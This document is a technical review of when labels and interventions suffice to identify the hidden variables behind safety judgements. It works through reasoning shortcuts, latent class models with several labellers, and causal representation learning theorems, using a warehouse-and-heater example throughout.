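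where the 1 is the correct map. This counts only networks that always report the same concepts for the same g. Mixtures of shortcuts are possible too.

"Red light or pedestrian" has four combinations, and only the empty road means "go", so the network must classify it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", and the network can classify each as any of the three. That gives 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with a third concept, "green light", in which the car may go only on green with no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop", so there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

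For rules that use probabilistic logic, a count of zero implies, under the same assumptions, that any network that fits the labels as well as possible has also learned the right concepts. But checking for swaps is not enough to establish a count of zero. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an example in which no swap of two concepts satisfies the constraints, but a longer cycle, in which each concept takes the next one's place, does.

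### Which remedies worked

The most effective remedy in the simplest experiments was to make the network process each object separately. In one task, the network was given two handwritten digits, with only their sum as a label. The training data included every pair of digits. The researchers trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system until they had 30 accurate models of each kind, and between 83% and 100% of each kind had learned a shortcut. None of the models learned a shortcut when they processed each digit separately.

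Separate processing would also remove all 26 shortcuts in the simpler driving example, because a pedestrian cannot affect the "red light" output if the network computes it from the traffic light alone. But someone must first specify which part of the image is the traffic light or build a detector to find it.

A network can also predict the labels perfectly without identifying the hidden variable when the training data leave out too many combinations of digits. Suppose the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. In a larger test with 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, all the systems processed digits separately and still learned shortcuts. The researchers tried labelling some concepts, requiring the network to reconstruct the image, and rewarding it for using a wide range of concepts. No single remedy raised the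 concept F1 above 54 out of 100 for any system. Combining remedies raised it to 96 and 99 for two systems but only 62 for the third.

Requiring a network to reconstruct the original image discourages it from merging digits, because a network that classifies both 3 and 5 as the same digit cannot redraw the image. The requirement does not rule out swapped digits, since a network that consistently classifies 3 as 5 and 5 as 3 can still redraw the image perfectly.

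The researchers also used real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The scores below are F1 out of 100.

| Training of the driving system | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with a reward for varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Both additions | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The system trained only on action labels was almost the best at choosing actions but the worst at identifying concepts. Shortcuts do not explain all of its low concept score, because even a network trained only on concept labels scored just 60.3 on concepts. Some concepts were hard to recognise, and some of the labels for left turns were poor. The action-label system scored about 21 points below that network, which is better evidence of shortcuts. For certain actions, it also reported the same set of concepts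 for every scene.

When no remedy removes a shortcut, the network's probabilities can at least reflect uncertainty about the concepts. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends giving equal probability to all the concept assignments that the labels cannot distinguish. Many systems cannot do this because they predict each concept independently. If the label shows that exactly one of two concepts is present, but not which one, each possibility should get a probability of 0.5. A system that gives each concept an independent probability of 0.5 assigns 0.25 to both being present and 0.25 to neither, although the label rules out these two cases.

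Training several networks to disagree wherever possible avoids the problem. One network might confuse pedestrians with red lights and another might do the reverse, so their average prediction is uncertain about those two concepts but confident about green lights. Marconato and colleagues report in their 2025 overview that 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice, and that asking people to label the most uncertain concepts reduces the number of concept labels needed.

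### When the harmful set is enough

All of these cases fall under the condition from Jiao and colleagues that situations with the same distribution of observations must get the same answer. In symbols, let π(u) be the class of all states equivalent to state u in this sense. A quantity h(u) is recoverable in principle if and only if some function h̄ satisfies

h(u) = h̄(π(u)) for every state u.

Any procedure can use only the observations, so its answers have the same distribution for two states in the same class. If those states require different answers, the procedure cannot always be right about both.

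Jiao and colleagues tested this with two fair coin flips, A and B, and a sensor that reported A correctly 80% of the time and did not respond to B. With 16 readings, increasing the learner's capacity cut its error on A from 50% to 0.4%, but its error on B stayed at 50%. A more capable AI would be no better at guessing B from this sensor. Adding a sensor that responded to B removed this limit.

The condition also applies to behaviour labels if a "state" is a whole explanation of the danger and the "observations" are the labelled records it would produce. In warehouse 1, "red crates burn" and "solvent crates burn" produce the same records, so the labels do not identify which variable matters. The labels still identify the set of harmful placements in that building, because both explanations give the same result for every crate there. Similarly, every rotated version of V and H gives the same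 danger scores, and every driving shortcut stops the car in the same scenes.

An overseer who will use the rule only in warehouse 1, and only while the supply of crates stays the same, loses nothing by banning red crates from the heater. Marconato and colleagues likewise conclude in their overview that shortcuts do no damage if the only aims are accurate labels and compliance with the rule.

New combinations of colour and contents can end this agreement. Jiao and colleagues distinguish structural ambiguity, which exists if any two states look the same but require different answers, from structural risk, which is the error this ambiguity causes given how common the states are. A red crate of water and a red crate of solvent look the same to the robot, so the ambiguity exists in both warehouses. In warehouse 1 the risk is zero because red crates of water never occur. Warehouse 2 has many, and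 one labelled safe beside the heater would refute the colour rule, so a second environment can help.

No new scene under the old rule would expose the driving shortcut, because the swapped concepts give the right label in every combination. The shortcut becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when people are in the road. A formal check that the vehicle always stops for a "pedestrian" could miss the fault, because it would use the network's own concept of a pedestrian.

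Choosing how to change the situation also requires knowing the variable itself. The warehouse manager may need to choose between sealing the crates, which lowers V, and cooling the room, which lowers H. The danger scores identify which placements are harmful now, but they are consistent with different versions of V and H, which imply different effects of sealing the crates.

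## How many kinds of label are enough to identify the variable?

A single danger score gives only the sum of vapour and heat, so an overseer who wants to separate the two needs more labels. Which kind depends on whether the raw observation contains the hidden variable. If only the officers know what a crate holds, several of them must label the same placement. If the camera image contains the variable along with many others, the overseer needs labels that answer different questions.

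### Three officers and one hidden variable

Suppose the content cannot be inferred from the image, as in warehouse 2. Each officer may miss some solvent crates and wrongly flag some crates without solvent, at rates the overseer does not know. Statisticians call this a latent class model if the officers' errors are independent given the content. With p officers, there are 2p + 1 unknowns, which are two error rates per officer and the share of solvent crates. The labels have 2ᵖ possible combinations, whose frequencies sum to 1, so they supply 2ᵖ − 1 independent quantities.

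| Officers | Quantities the labels supply | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

Two officers are therefore too few. Suppose 20% of crates hold solvent, officer A flags 90% of those and 10% of the others, and officer B flags 80% of those and 20% of the others. The label frequencies would be exactly the same if 50% of crates held solvent, A flagged 50% of those and 2% of the others, and B flagged 64% of those and none of the others.

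A third officer, C, who flags 70% of solvent crates and 10% of the others, settles the matter. Code "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0, let p now stand for the share of solvent crates, and let dⱼ be the difference between officer j's two flagging rates. The covariance of two officers' labels is

Cᵢⱼ = p(1 − p) dᵢdⱼ.

Multiplying all three officers' deviations from their own averages and taking the mean gives

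T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) d₁d₂d₃.

The officers' rates cancel in the ratio

T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p)).

The ratio here is 2.25, which gives two solutions, p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. They describe the same crates with the two class names swapped. In the second solution, officers flag "solvent" crates less often than other crates. An overseer who knows that at least one officer does better than chance can rule out this solution, because the covariances show whether the other officers do too. If an officer's labels are unrelated to content, two of the covariances are zero and the calculation fails.

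Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, extend this reasoning to more classes, using a theorem that Kruskal published in 1977. For each of three labellers, write a table with one row per class, giving the probability of each label. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. With r classes, all of which occur, the labels fix every parameter except the names of the classes if

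I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

For two classes, three officers who can tell them apart score 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is just enough.

A model can have more quantities than unknowns and still have infinitely many solutions. Allman and colleagues cite one with three classes and four yes/no labels, which has 14 unknowns and 15 quantities. They prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes/no labels are enough for r classes, for almost all parameter values, where the brackets mean rounding up. If crates may hold solvent, batteries or neither, there are three classes, so five officers giving yes/no labels are enough. Three officers are enough if each chooses among three grades of danger, since 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 exceeds the required 8. Both results assume that the overseer knows how many classes there are.

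Labels from one officer can sometimes be enough, instead of labels from three, if the content of one crate helps to predict the content of the next. The sequence is a hidden Markov model if each crate's content depends only on the content of the crate before it, and each label depends only on the current crate. When there are two kinds of content, the frequencies of three consecutive labels are then enough to identify the variable for almost all parameter values.

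Knowing the rates also lets the overseer use the labels to estimate how likely an individual crate is to hold solvent. The probability is 98% if A, B and C all flag the crate, and 16% if only A does. It stays at 20% for a crate that no officer has labelled.

### A blind spot that all labellers share

Suppose the three officers rely on smell, and half of the solvent crates have airtight seals. The officers flag the sealed solvent crates only as often as harmless ones. Their errors are no longer independent given a crate's contents, because they all tend to miss the same solvent crates.

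The calculation would then give 10% as the share of crates that hold solvent, and the model would fit the labels perfectly, but the class it found would be "crates that smell of solvent". As with the dented crates, adding more officers with the same source of information would not help.

Treating sealed solvent as a third class doesn't help. Allman and colleagues point out that if two classes produce the same labels, their shares can vary freely as long as the sum stays fixed. So sealed solvent could make up anywhere from none to nearly all of the remaining 90% of crates. Three officers who read the shipping papers and make independent mistakes would find the right share.

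### Several scores for one image

When the image contains the variable, the robot can in principle compute it for crates that no one has labelled. Ahuja and colleagues model this case with d independent variables Z, which produce an image X = g(Z) through an invertible function g, and k labels,

Y = ΓZ + N.

Γ is a table of unknown weights, and N is noise that has mean zero and is independent of Z. For yes/no labels, the weighted sums determine the probability of a "yes". A network with a linear last layer learns to predict all k labels from the image. The inputs to that layer are the network's representation, and the method requires them to be statistically independent of each other.

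The first theorem covers the case of as many labels as variables. If the weights are not redundant and no variable is Gaussian, the representation equals the true variables except for their order and scale. The best possible predictor outputs ΓZ, where Γ is the matrix of weights and Z is the vector of true variables, so the representation must be AZ for some invertible matrix A. The labels therefore reduce an arbitrary nonlinear mixture to a linear one. The independence of the representation's components then removes the linear mixing. By a theorem of Darmois, if two independent quantities are weighted sums of the same independent variables, any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. No variable here is Gaussian, so each enters only one component.

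In the warehouse, an officer might give separate scores for fire and fumes, both of which depend on vapour and heat but in different proportions. The overseer would not need to know the proportions, but if the fume score were always twice the fire score, the two would count as one label. If vapour and heat were Gaussian, rotated versions of them would still fit the labels, even with two scores. If g were not invertible, the image might lack one of the variables. Independence seems the most doubtful assumption in practice, because drivers who know about solvent keep it in cool places, which makes vapour and heat negatively correlated.

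The second theorem needs only one label, but its assumptions are much stronger. The variables, each multiplied by its weight in the label, must all have the same distribution, so vapour and heat would have to contribute to the danger in statistically identical ways. The logarithm of that distribution's density must be a polynomial whose degree grows at least in proportion to the number of variables.

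The theorem requires a log-density of high degree to exclude rotations. A Gaussian log-density has degree 2, so an alternative set of variables only has to preserve the total, which the label fixes, and the sum of squares. The rotations of three equally weighted Gaussian variables preserve both. With a higher degree, the alternative must also preserve the sums of cubes, fourth powers and so on, until only reorderings of the variables remain. The theorem also restricts which functions the network may learn. An overseer could hardly check either condition without already knowing the variables.

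Ahuja and colleagues tested a simpler two-step method, which trains the network on the labels and then applies linear ICA to its representation. They used 16, 24 or 50 simulated variables and 5,000 examples, with the number of labels ranging from half the number of variables to an equal number. With numerical labels, the ICA step recovered the variables much better than ordinary training did in every setting, even with half as many labels as variables. With yes/no labels, the gains were smaller, and there was no gain with 50 variables or with 24 variables and 12 labels. The researchers attribute this to the network's failure to learn the best possible predictor from yes/no labels.

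All the methods predicted the labels about equally well, so prediction accuracy did not show which one had found the variables. The simulated variables were coin flips, so the experiments did not test the second theorem, which requires continuous variables.

### Which comes first, the label or the variable?

An older group of theorems assumes that labels produce the variables. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the hidden variables are independent once the label is known, and that the label changes the distribution of each. If the label changes m parameters for each of n variables, the theorem requires at least nm + 1 different label values. For vapour and heat, a label that changes both the mean and the spread of each needs at least five values. The method then recovers the variables up to their order and a separate transformation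 of each. If the variables are Gaussian and the label shifts only their means, they can be recovered only up to a linear mixture, however many values the label has.

In a simulation with five variables and 40 label values, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was above 0.95, while three methods that ignored the labels failed. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew their claim that the theorem also covers discrete observations.

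*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary training to classify images can have a similar effect. In the paper's model, each class has a centre on a sphere, and members scatter around their centre in the same way for every class. If there are enough classes and their centres are sufficiently spread out, the network recovers the underlying variables up to a linear transformation. A safe/unsafe label supplies only two centres, and an unsafe class containing fires, fumes and falling crates would be unlikely to have a single centre.

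In safety judgements, the variables usually cause the label rather than the reverse, as in the model of Ahuja and colleagues. The officer looks at the crate and the heater and then decides. This breaks the assumption that the variables are independent given the label. Suppose vapour and heat are independent overall, and a placement is unsafe when their sum is high. Among unsafe placements, a crate that gives off little vapour must be standing somewhere hot, so vapour and heat are correlated.

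Some labels do come first. If the manager stages five kinds of fire drill and the kind determines which crates and heaters the staff use, the name of the drill meets the requirements of the older theorems. The name of a supplier might also meet them, if the supplier affects vapour and heat separately. Such a label works like the name of an environment and involves no judgement about safety.

### Labels that depend on only a few variables

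Drivers' habits may make vapour and heat correlated, so a method that doesn't assume the variables are independent would be useful. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, instead assume that each label depends on only a few of the variables. Their method looks for a representation from which every label can be predicted with as few components as possible. Predicting a label that depends on vapour alone takes two components if the representation mixes vapour with heat, but only one if it separates them.

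The theorem requires that, for every variable, the labels that do not depend on it together depend on all the others. This condition would fail if heat mattered only to labels that also depended on vapour. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that some groups of variables would then stay mixed. The weights must also vary continuously among labels that use the same variables, and the theorem assumes infinitely many labelling tasks. But the variables may be correlated, and the function from variables to image need not be invertible.

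They tested the method on pictures of simple coloured shapes. It kept working when the underlying variables were strongly correlated, while label training combined with ICA did much worse. They did not study how to choose the strength of the sparsity penalty, which cannot be chosen by measuring accuracy on fresh labels. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) adapts a related proof to reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI's output.

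*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) objects that experiments with this approach used more than 100,000 tasks. Its method first trains one network on many tasks. If the number of tasks with linearly independent weights is at least the number of variables, the network recovers the variables up to a linear mixture. To undo the mixture, the method assumes that in each task some variables cause the label and others are effects of it, and that this division changes between tasks. In the warehouse, an effect could be warning tape that workers put on a crate after a bad score. With 20 simulated variables and 500 tasks, the average correlation with the true variables was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the setting. The best alternative method reached about 0.80.

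The researchers also used the method to train models to predict 80 properties of superconductors from their chemical formulae. The true variables are unknown for superconductors, so they trained each model five times and measured how well the results agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Variables in the model | Agreement up to a linear mixture | Agreement up to order and scale |
|---|---|---|
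| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Chen and colleagues infer that the 80 properties amount to at most 10 to 20 independent tasks. Agreement between runs does not prove that the variables are the real ones, but the falling scores suggest that labels can contain much less independent information than their number implies.

### Recovering only the relevant variables

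An image may depend on hundreds of variables, most of which an overseer doesn't need. Several recent results recover only those that affect the labels. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) considers labels that are noisy weighted sums of a few directions in the data. Labels from enough different tasks identify the space that these directions span, but not the individual directions within it. The overseer must also know which task each label came from. If the data are pooled and the weights average to zero across tasks, the average product of observation and label is also zero, so it can't be used to find the space.

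Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, prove a similar result without assuming any particular form for the label or the distribution. An ordinary model may use more variables than the task requires and mix relevant ones with irrelevant ones. If the model must use as few variables as possible, those it keeps are an invertible function of the relevant ones alone. The overseer would get vapour and heat separated from colour and lighting, though the two might be mixed with each other. That would be enough to decide which placements to forbid.

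The theorem requires the label's sensitivity to the relevant variables to change from one situation to another, in enough independent ways. The simple danger score V + H does not meet this condition, because one extra unit of vapour always adds as much danger as one extra unit of heat, so a model can use the sum as its only variable. V × H does meet it, because extra vapour adds more danger where it is hot. In simulations where a fifth of the variables were relevant, the method captured most of the information in those variables and little from the rest. In a test on generated pictures of cats with glasses, hats or ties, which the researchers judged by eye, the cat's colour became mixed up with the accessories when they removed the sparsity penalty.

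*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) uses filtered collections of data to recover concepts, which it defines as directions in some representation of the data. A filtered collection contains examples for which a noisy reading of one or more concepts has a particular value, such as images of crates with strong vapour. To recover n concepts, the theorem requires one unfiltered collection and n + 1 filtered ones, however many other variables there are. For example, five concepts need 7 collections, even if the images depend on 1,000 variables. For any two concepts, at least one collection must filter on the first and not on the second. The noise in the readings must be Gaussian, but the concepts may be correlated, and the overseer does not need to know which concepts each collection was filtered on.

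In simulations with two to four concepts, the average correlation with the true values was between 0.86 and 0.98. Rajendran and colleagues also used their framework to steer LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, towards truthful answers. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing steering method. They assumed that the model already represented truth as a direction and used pairs of true and false answers to find it, so this experiment does not test the theorem.

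### What to ask the safety officer

If the overseer asks only whether each placement is safe or unsafe, each answer gives one bit, whatever the reason for it. Suppose that three variables matter, and that the overseer instead asks for a severity score for each type of harm and each victim.

| Question on the form | Vapour | Heat | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad a fire could this start? | Yes | Yes | No |
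| How much damage could the building suffer? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How badly could fumes hurt a worker? | Yes | No | No |
| How badly could a falling crate hurt a worker? | No | No | Yes |

If the building can be damaged only by fire, the second answer repeats the first, so the form contains three independent questions. There are also three variables, so the first theorem of Ahuja and colleagues could apply if the variables are independent and not Gaussian. Without the question about fumes, vapour and heat would always appear in the same combination, and the answers could not be used to separate them.

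If the variables are correlated, the overseer would need the approach of Lachapelle and colleagues, and this form fails their coverage condition because every question that involves heat also involves vapour. Adding a question about melted packaging, which depends only on heat, would fix that. The overseer would still need many more sets of answers, for instance from officers who weigh vapour and heat differently when they judge a fire.

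Numerical labels are also better than yes/no labels. Experiments that used them worked more reliably, and with three possible contents, a three-grade scale reduces the required number of officers from five to three.

The officer can fill in this form without having heard of solvent, because the questions name harms, not causes. But the overseer must think of the harms in advance, and the officer must judge each one separately. An officer who has already decided that a placement is bad may score every harm as severe, and the four answers would then provide no more information than one label.

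## What do interventions and multiple environments add?

The colour rule predicts every label in warehouse 1 but fails in warehouse 2, where colour and content are unrelated. If officers apply the same standard in both warehouses, they will mark 60% of the red crates and 60% of the others in warehouse 2 as unsafe beside the heater, so colour cannot be what makes a crate burn.

Adding the second building rules out a wrong variable but doesn't identify the right one, because the labels still fit any property that all the solvent crates have and no other crates do, such as a type of lid.

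The manager could also rule out colour inside warehouse 1 by repainting the crates at random. Officers who read the shipping papers would still mark 30% of placements unsafe in each colour. This intervention changes only the colour, whereas a second building may differ in many ways.

### A stricter officer can look like a different warehouse

One possible difference is the officer. Let p be the share of crates that hold solvent, t the share of solvent crates that the officer flags, and f the share of other crates that the officer flags. The share of unsafe labels is then

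u = p·t + (1 − p)·f.

This share rises from 30% in warehouse 1 to 60% in warehouse 2, and at least two explanations fit.

| | Solvent crates (p) | Solvent crates flagged (t) | Other crates flagged (f) | Unsafe labels (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse 1 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Warehouse 2, more solvent | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Warehouse 2, stricter officer | 30% | 100% | 43% | 60% |

A second label on each placement would not expose the change if both officers had the same training, just as it would not expose the shared belief about dented crates. Even the case against the colour rule weakens, because the labels would look the same if red crates really were the dangerous ones and officers in warehouse 2 flagged 60% of each colour for their own reasons.

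von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, make the general point that data from several environments need not help if the distributions can differ in arbitrary ways. Something has to stay the same. When the data include labels, the labelling rule has to be one of the things that stay the same, or the overseer has to know how it changed.

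A simple check is to give the warehouse 2 officer ten crates that the warehouse 1 officer marked safe. An officer with the same standard would pass all ten, while one who flags 43% of harmless crates would have only a 0.4% chance of passing them all. But the check covers only the kinds of crate in the sample, and the new officer may be stricter about goods that warehouse 1 never stored. Records of fires would avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's standard.

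### One intervention too few

Most theorems about environments concern recovering the underlying variables from images without labels. Labels could then show which variable matters. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest version, in which the variables affect each other linearly and the observations are weighted sums of them.

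Their numerical example of what can go wrong fits the warehouse well. Let V be a crate's vapour and H the heat where it stands, both measured from their averages. Drivers put crates with strong vapour in cool places, so H = −V + E, where E is the part of the heat that has nothing to do with vapour. Suppose the brightness of two pixels is

X₁ = 2V − 2H and X₂ = 2H − V.

A new supplier then delivers crates whose vapour varies less, which is an intervention on V. Because E = H + V, the same two pixels are also

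X₁ = 4V − 2E and X₂ = 2E − 3V,

both before and after the change of supplier. A model with the independent variables V and E therefore fits the images exactly as well as the true model. The difference matters for safety. The danger score in the earlier example was V + H, which equals E, so an overseer who adopted the rival model would conclude that vapour has no effect on danger. That would be true only while the drivers kept compensating for strong vapour.

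An intervention on heat rules out the rival model. If a robot assigns crates to places at random, heat no longer depends on vapour, so H + V rises with V. Under the rival model, the intervention would have to create a link between that model's two variables, but a perfect intervention can only remove links.

Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention per hidden variable, plus data from an ordinary environment, is enough to identify the variables and their direct links in the linear case, and that fewer interventions are not enough in the worst case. The method compares the inverse covariance matrix of the observations before and after each intervention. The difference has rank 1 if the variable intervened on has no causes among the other hidden variables, and rank 2 otherwise. The method can therefore find the variables without causes first, remove their contribution and continue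 down the causal order. Soft interventions reveal only which variables lie upstream of which, not the variables themselves or all the direct links.

In 500 random models with five underlying variables and ten observed ones, the errors shrank as the number of samples grew from 2,500 to 250,000. The researchers also built a simulation from measurements of gene activity in lung cancer cells. Because the effects were smaller, they used between 1 million and 100 million samples, far more than the 90,000 cells in the original data. An overseer with a few thousand images may get results far from those the theorem guarantees for unlimited data.

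### From linear sums to camera images

Vapour and heat need not affect each other linearly. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows any causal relationship between the variables but keeps the mixing function linear, and one perfect intervention per variable is still enough. The method uses the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the density. An intervention on heat changes the score only in the coordinates for heat and its direct causes, so the method looks for a representation of the environments in which their scores differ in as few coordinates as possible.

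A camera image depends nonlinearly on vapour and heat. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, allow any smooth one-to-one mixing function, but assume that the underlying variables are Gaussian and affect each other linearly. One perfect intervention per variable is then enough to recover the variables up to order and scale, even if the overseer doesn't know which intervention targeted which variable.

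Counterexamples show that several weaker kinds of intervention aren't enough. If every intervention changes only the random variation in a variable and not how its causes affect it, any causal graph fits the data. Holding a variable at a constant value isn't enough either when the mixing is nonlinear. The manager would have to vary the heat at random rather than fix it at 20 °C.

Buchholz and colleagues tested the idea by training a network to distinguish ordinary images of coloured balls from images taken after an intervention. The balls' coordinates were the hidden variables, and the interventions shifted their averages. The average correlation between recovered and true coordinates was 0.87 with two balls, 0.94 with five and 0.89 with ten, against 0.19 to 0.31 for a network that did not use the interventions in this way. In a separate test with linear mixing, the interventions cut each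 variable off from its causes and changed its variance without shifting its average. The correlation for the same kind of network was then 0.05. The theorem also covers this case, so the failure came from the training, which often got stuck far from the best solution.

### Why two perfect interventions separate vapour from heat

Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the linearity assumptions. Their proof for two variables shows what each intervention contributes. Here p(v) is the density of vapour, p(h | v) is the density of heat given vapour, and a tilde marks a density that an intervention has changed.

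| Environment | Joint density of vapour and heat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | p(v) · p(h \| v) |
| Perfect intervention on vapour | p̃(v) · p(h \| v) |
| Perfect intervention on heat | p(v) · p̃(h) |

Suppose a rival model explains the same images with variables V′ and H′, whose densities are q and q̃. Both models can be inverted, so each pair (v′, h′) corresponds to exactly one pair (v, h). In the ordinary environment,

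q(v′) · q(h′ | v′) = p(v) · p(h | v) · |det J|,

where |det J| measures how much the correspondence stretches a small area. The equation for the vapour intervention is the same except for the tildes on q(v′) and p(v). Dividing one equation by the other cancels the stretching factor and everything about heat:

q̃(v′) / q(v′) = p̃(v) / p(v).

The left side does not depend on h′, so neither does the right. The theorem assumes that the ratio on the right always rises or always falls with v, so v does not depend on h′ either. True vapour is therefore a function of V′ alone.

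In the heat environment, the factors for vapour now cancel as well, which leaves

q̃(h′) = p̃(h) · |∂h/∂h′|

for every value of v′. At each v′, the correspondence must turn one fixed distribution into another. Only two smooth one-to-one functions can do this. One preserves the ranking of the values and the other reverses it. The correspondence cannot jump from one to the other as v′ varies, so h does not depend on v′. The rival model has found vapour and heat and merely measures them on different scales.

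The last step needs a perfect intervention. With a soft intervention, the densities of heat would still depend on vapour, and the two could stay mixed.

In the rival model, the vapour intervention might still act on H′ and the heat intervention on V′. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the densities are not fine-tuned to each other. Formally, some continuous function of the ratio p̃(h)/p(h | v) must have a different average in the ordinary environment than under the vapour intervention. They argue that randomly chosen mechanisms should satisfy this condition.

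For more than two variables, the theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each. The overseer must know which two sets of images form a pair, but not which variable the pair concerns. To intervene on vapour, the manager could load crates with canisters that release random amounts of it, first from a weak range and then from a stronger one. Everything except vapour cancels in the ratio of the two image sets' probability densities. Varici and colleagues show that an overseer who also has ordinary data doesn't need to know which sets form pairs.

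Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated 50 two-variable processes and fitted models with the correct and incorrect causal structure to each. The correct model usually fitted fresh data best, and it was the only one that recovered the variables. They also proved that no intervention data can remove the remaining ambiguity about the variables' scale. The overseer would therefore need labels or measurements to find which value of the recovered variable corresponds to a limit such as "no more than 50 parts per million of vapour".

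### Environments nobody designed

Real warehouses differ in their suppliers, staff and seasons, and any one of these differences may affect several variables. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) let every causal strength change at once. They assume linear mixing, linear causal relationships, the same causal graph in every environment, and random variation that is Gaussian for at most one variable and has a different distribution for each. With at least as many sufficiently diverse environments as variables, the overseer can recover the graph exactly. But a variable may stay mixed with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly affect everything the variable directly affects.

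Vapour is a surrounding parent of heat in the warehouse. It affects heat through the drivers' habits, and heat affects no other underlying variable. In environment e, let H = aₑV + E, where the strength aₑ depends on the drivers. For any fixed number c,

H + cV = (aₑ + c)V + E,

which has the same form as the equation for H. More environments of this kind cannot separate heat from the mixture. A perfect intervention on heat can, because it sets aₑ to exactly zero, and only c = 0 then leaves a variable that is independent of vapour. A soft intervention that brings aₑ very close to zero doesn't have this effect. Vapour has no causes of its own here, so an overseer who needs only vapour loses nothing.

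Large differences between environments can reduce the number of environments needed. Jin and Syrgkanis show that this number can grow with the square of the number of variables if each environment softly changes only one variable, but grows only linearly if all the variables change at once. In simulations with 5, 8 and 10 variables, their algorithm recovered the whole graph in about 80% of cases.

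*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* identifies the hidden variables up to the same ambiguity without assuming linear mixing. The interventions may be soft, affect several variables at once and have unknown targets. In the main theorem, each variable is a nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. A variable that affects no others then has a characteristic pattern of zeros in the third derivatives of the log density, which shows the direction of the causal links. Under the paper's conditions, detecting this pattern requires at least 8 environments for two causally linked variables and 16 for three that all affect one another in sequence.

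Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that far fewer environments can be enough, about log d for d variables. Their result covers a narrow class of models, in which causal relationships and mixing are linear and there is no sensor noise. Each intervention sets several unknown variables to zero at once. For every pair of variables, some environment must change the first and not the second, and another must do the opposite. The overseer also needs data from two settings between which each variable's random variation changes by a different factor, as it might between summer and winter.

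Changing several variables in each intervention reduces the number of interventions needed. With eight interventions, one can assign each variable a different set of four. There are 70 such sets, and none contains another, so eight interventions can cover 70 variables. Changing one variable at a time would take 70 interventions in the worst case. Lee and colleagues also give error bounds for finite samples, which most of the other theorems lack.

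The unknown mixing function accounts for much of the difficulty. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that if the overseer already records vapour, heat and every other relevant variable, two extra environments are enough to work out which affects which, however many variables there are. The causal relationships may take any invertible form, but the random influences on every variable must change between environments.

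The table compares the main results. Where it gives one perfect intervention per variable, the overseer also needs data from an ordinary environment.

| Result | Mixing function | Causal relationships | Environments | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues, linear case | Linear | Any | One perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
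| Buchholz and colleagues | Any invertible | Linear, Gaussian | One perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any invertible | Any | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | Order and a separate transformation of each variable |
| Varici and colleagues, general case | Any invertible | Any | Two perfect interventions per variable in unknown pairs, plus ordinary data | Order and a separate transformation of each variable |
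| Jin and Syrgkanis, linear case | Linear | Linear, non-Gaussian | At least one diverse environment per variable | Order and mixing with surrounding parents |
| *General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* | Any invertible | Nonlinear with Gaussian noise | Many diverse environments (8 for two linked variables) | Order and mixing with surrounding parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | About log d interventions on several variables each, plus a change in noise | Order and scale |

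### When a change affects a whole group

A manager who switches suppliers may change the vapour, weight and packaging of the crates together. If the mixing is linear, some of these changes can still help identify the variables. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) considers interventions that hold several variables constant at once. It uses the fact that these interventions leave the sparsest trace in the data when the representation matches the true variables.

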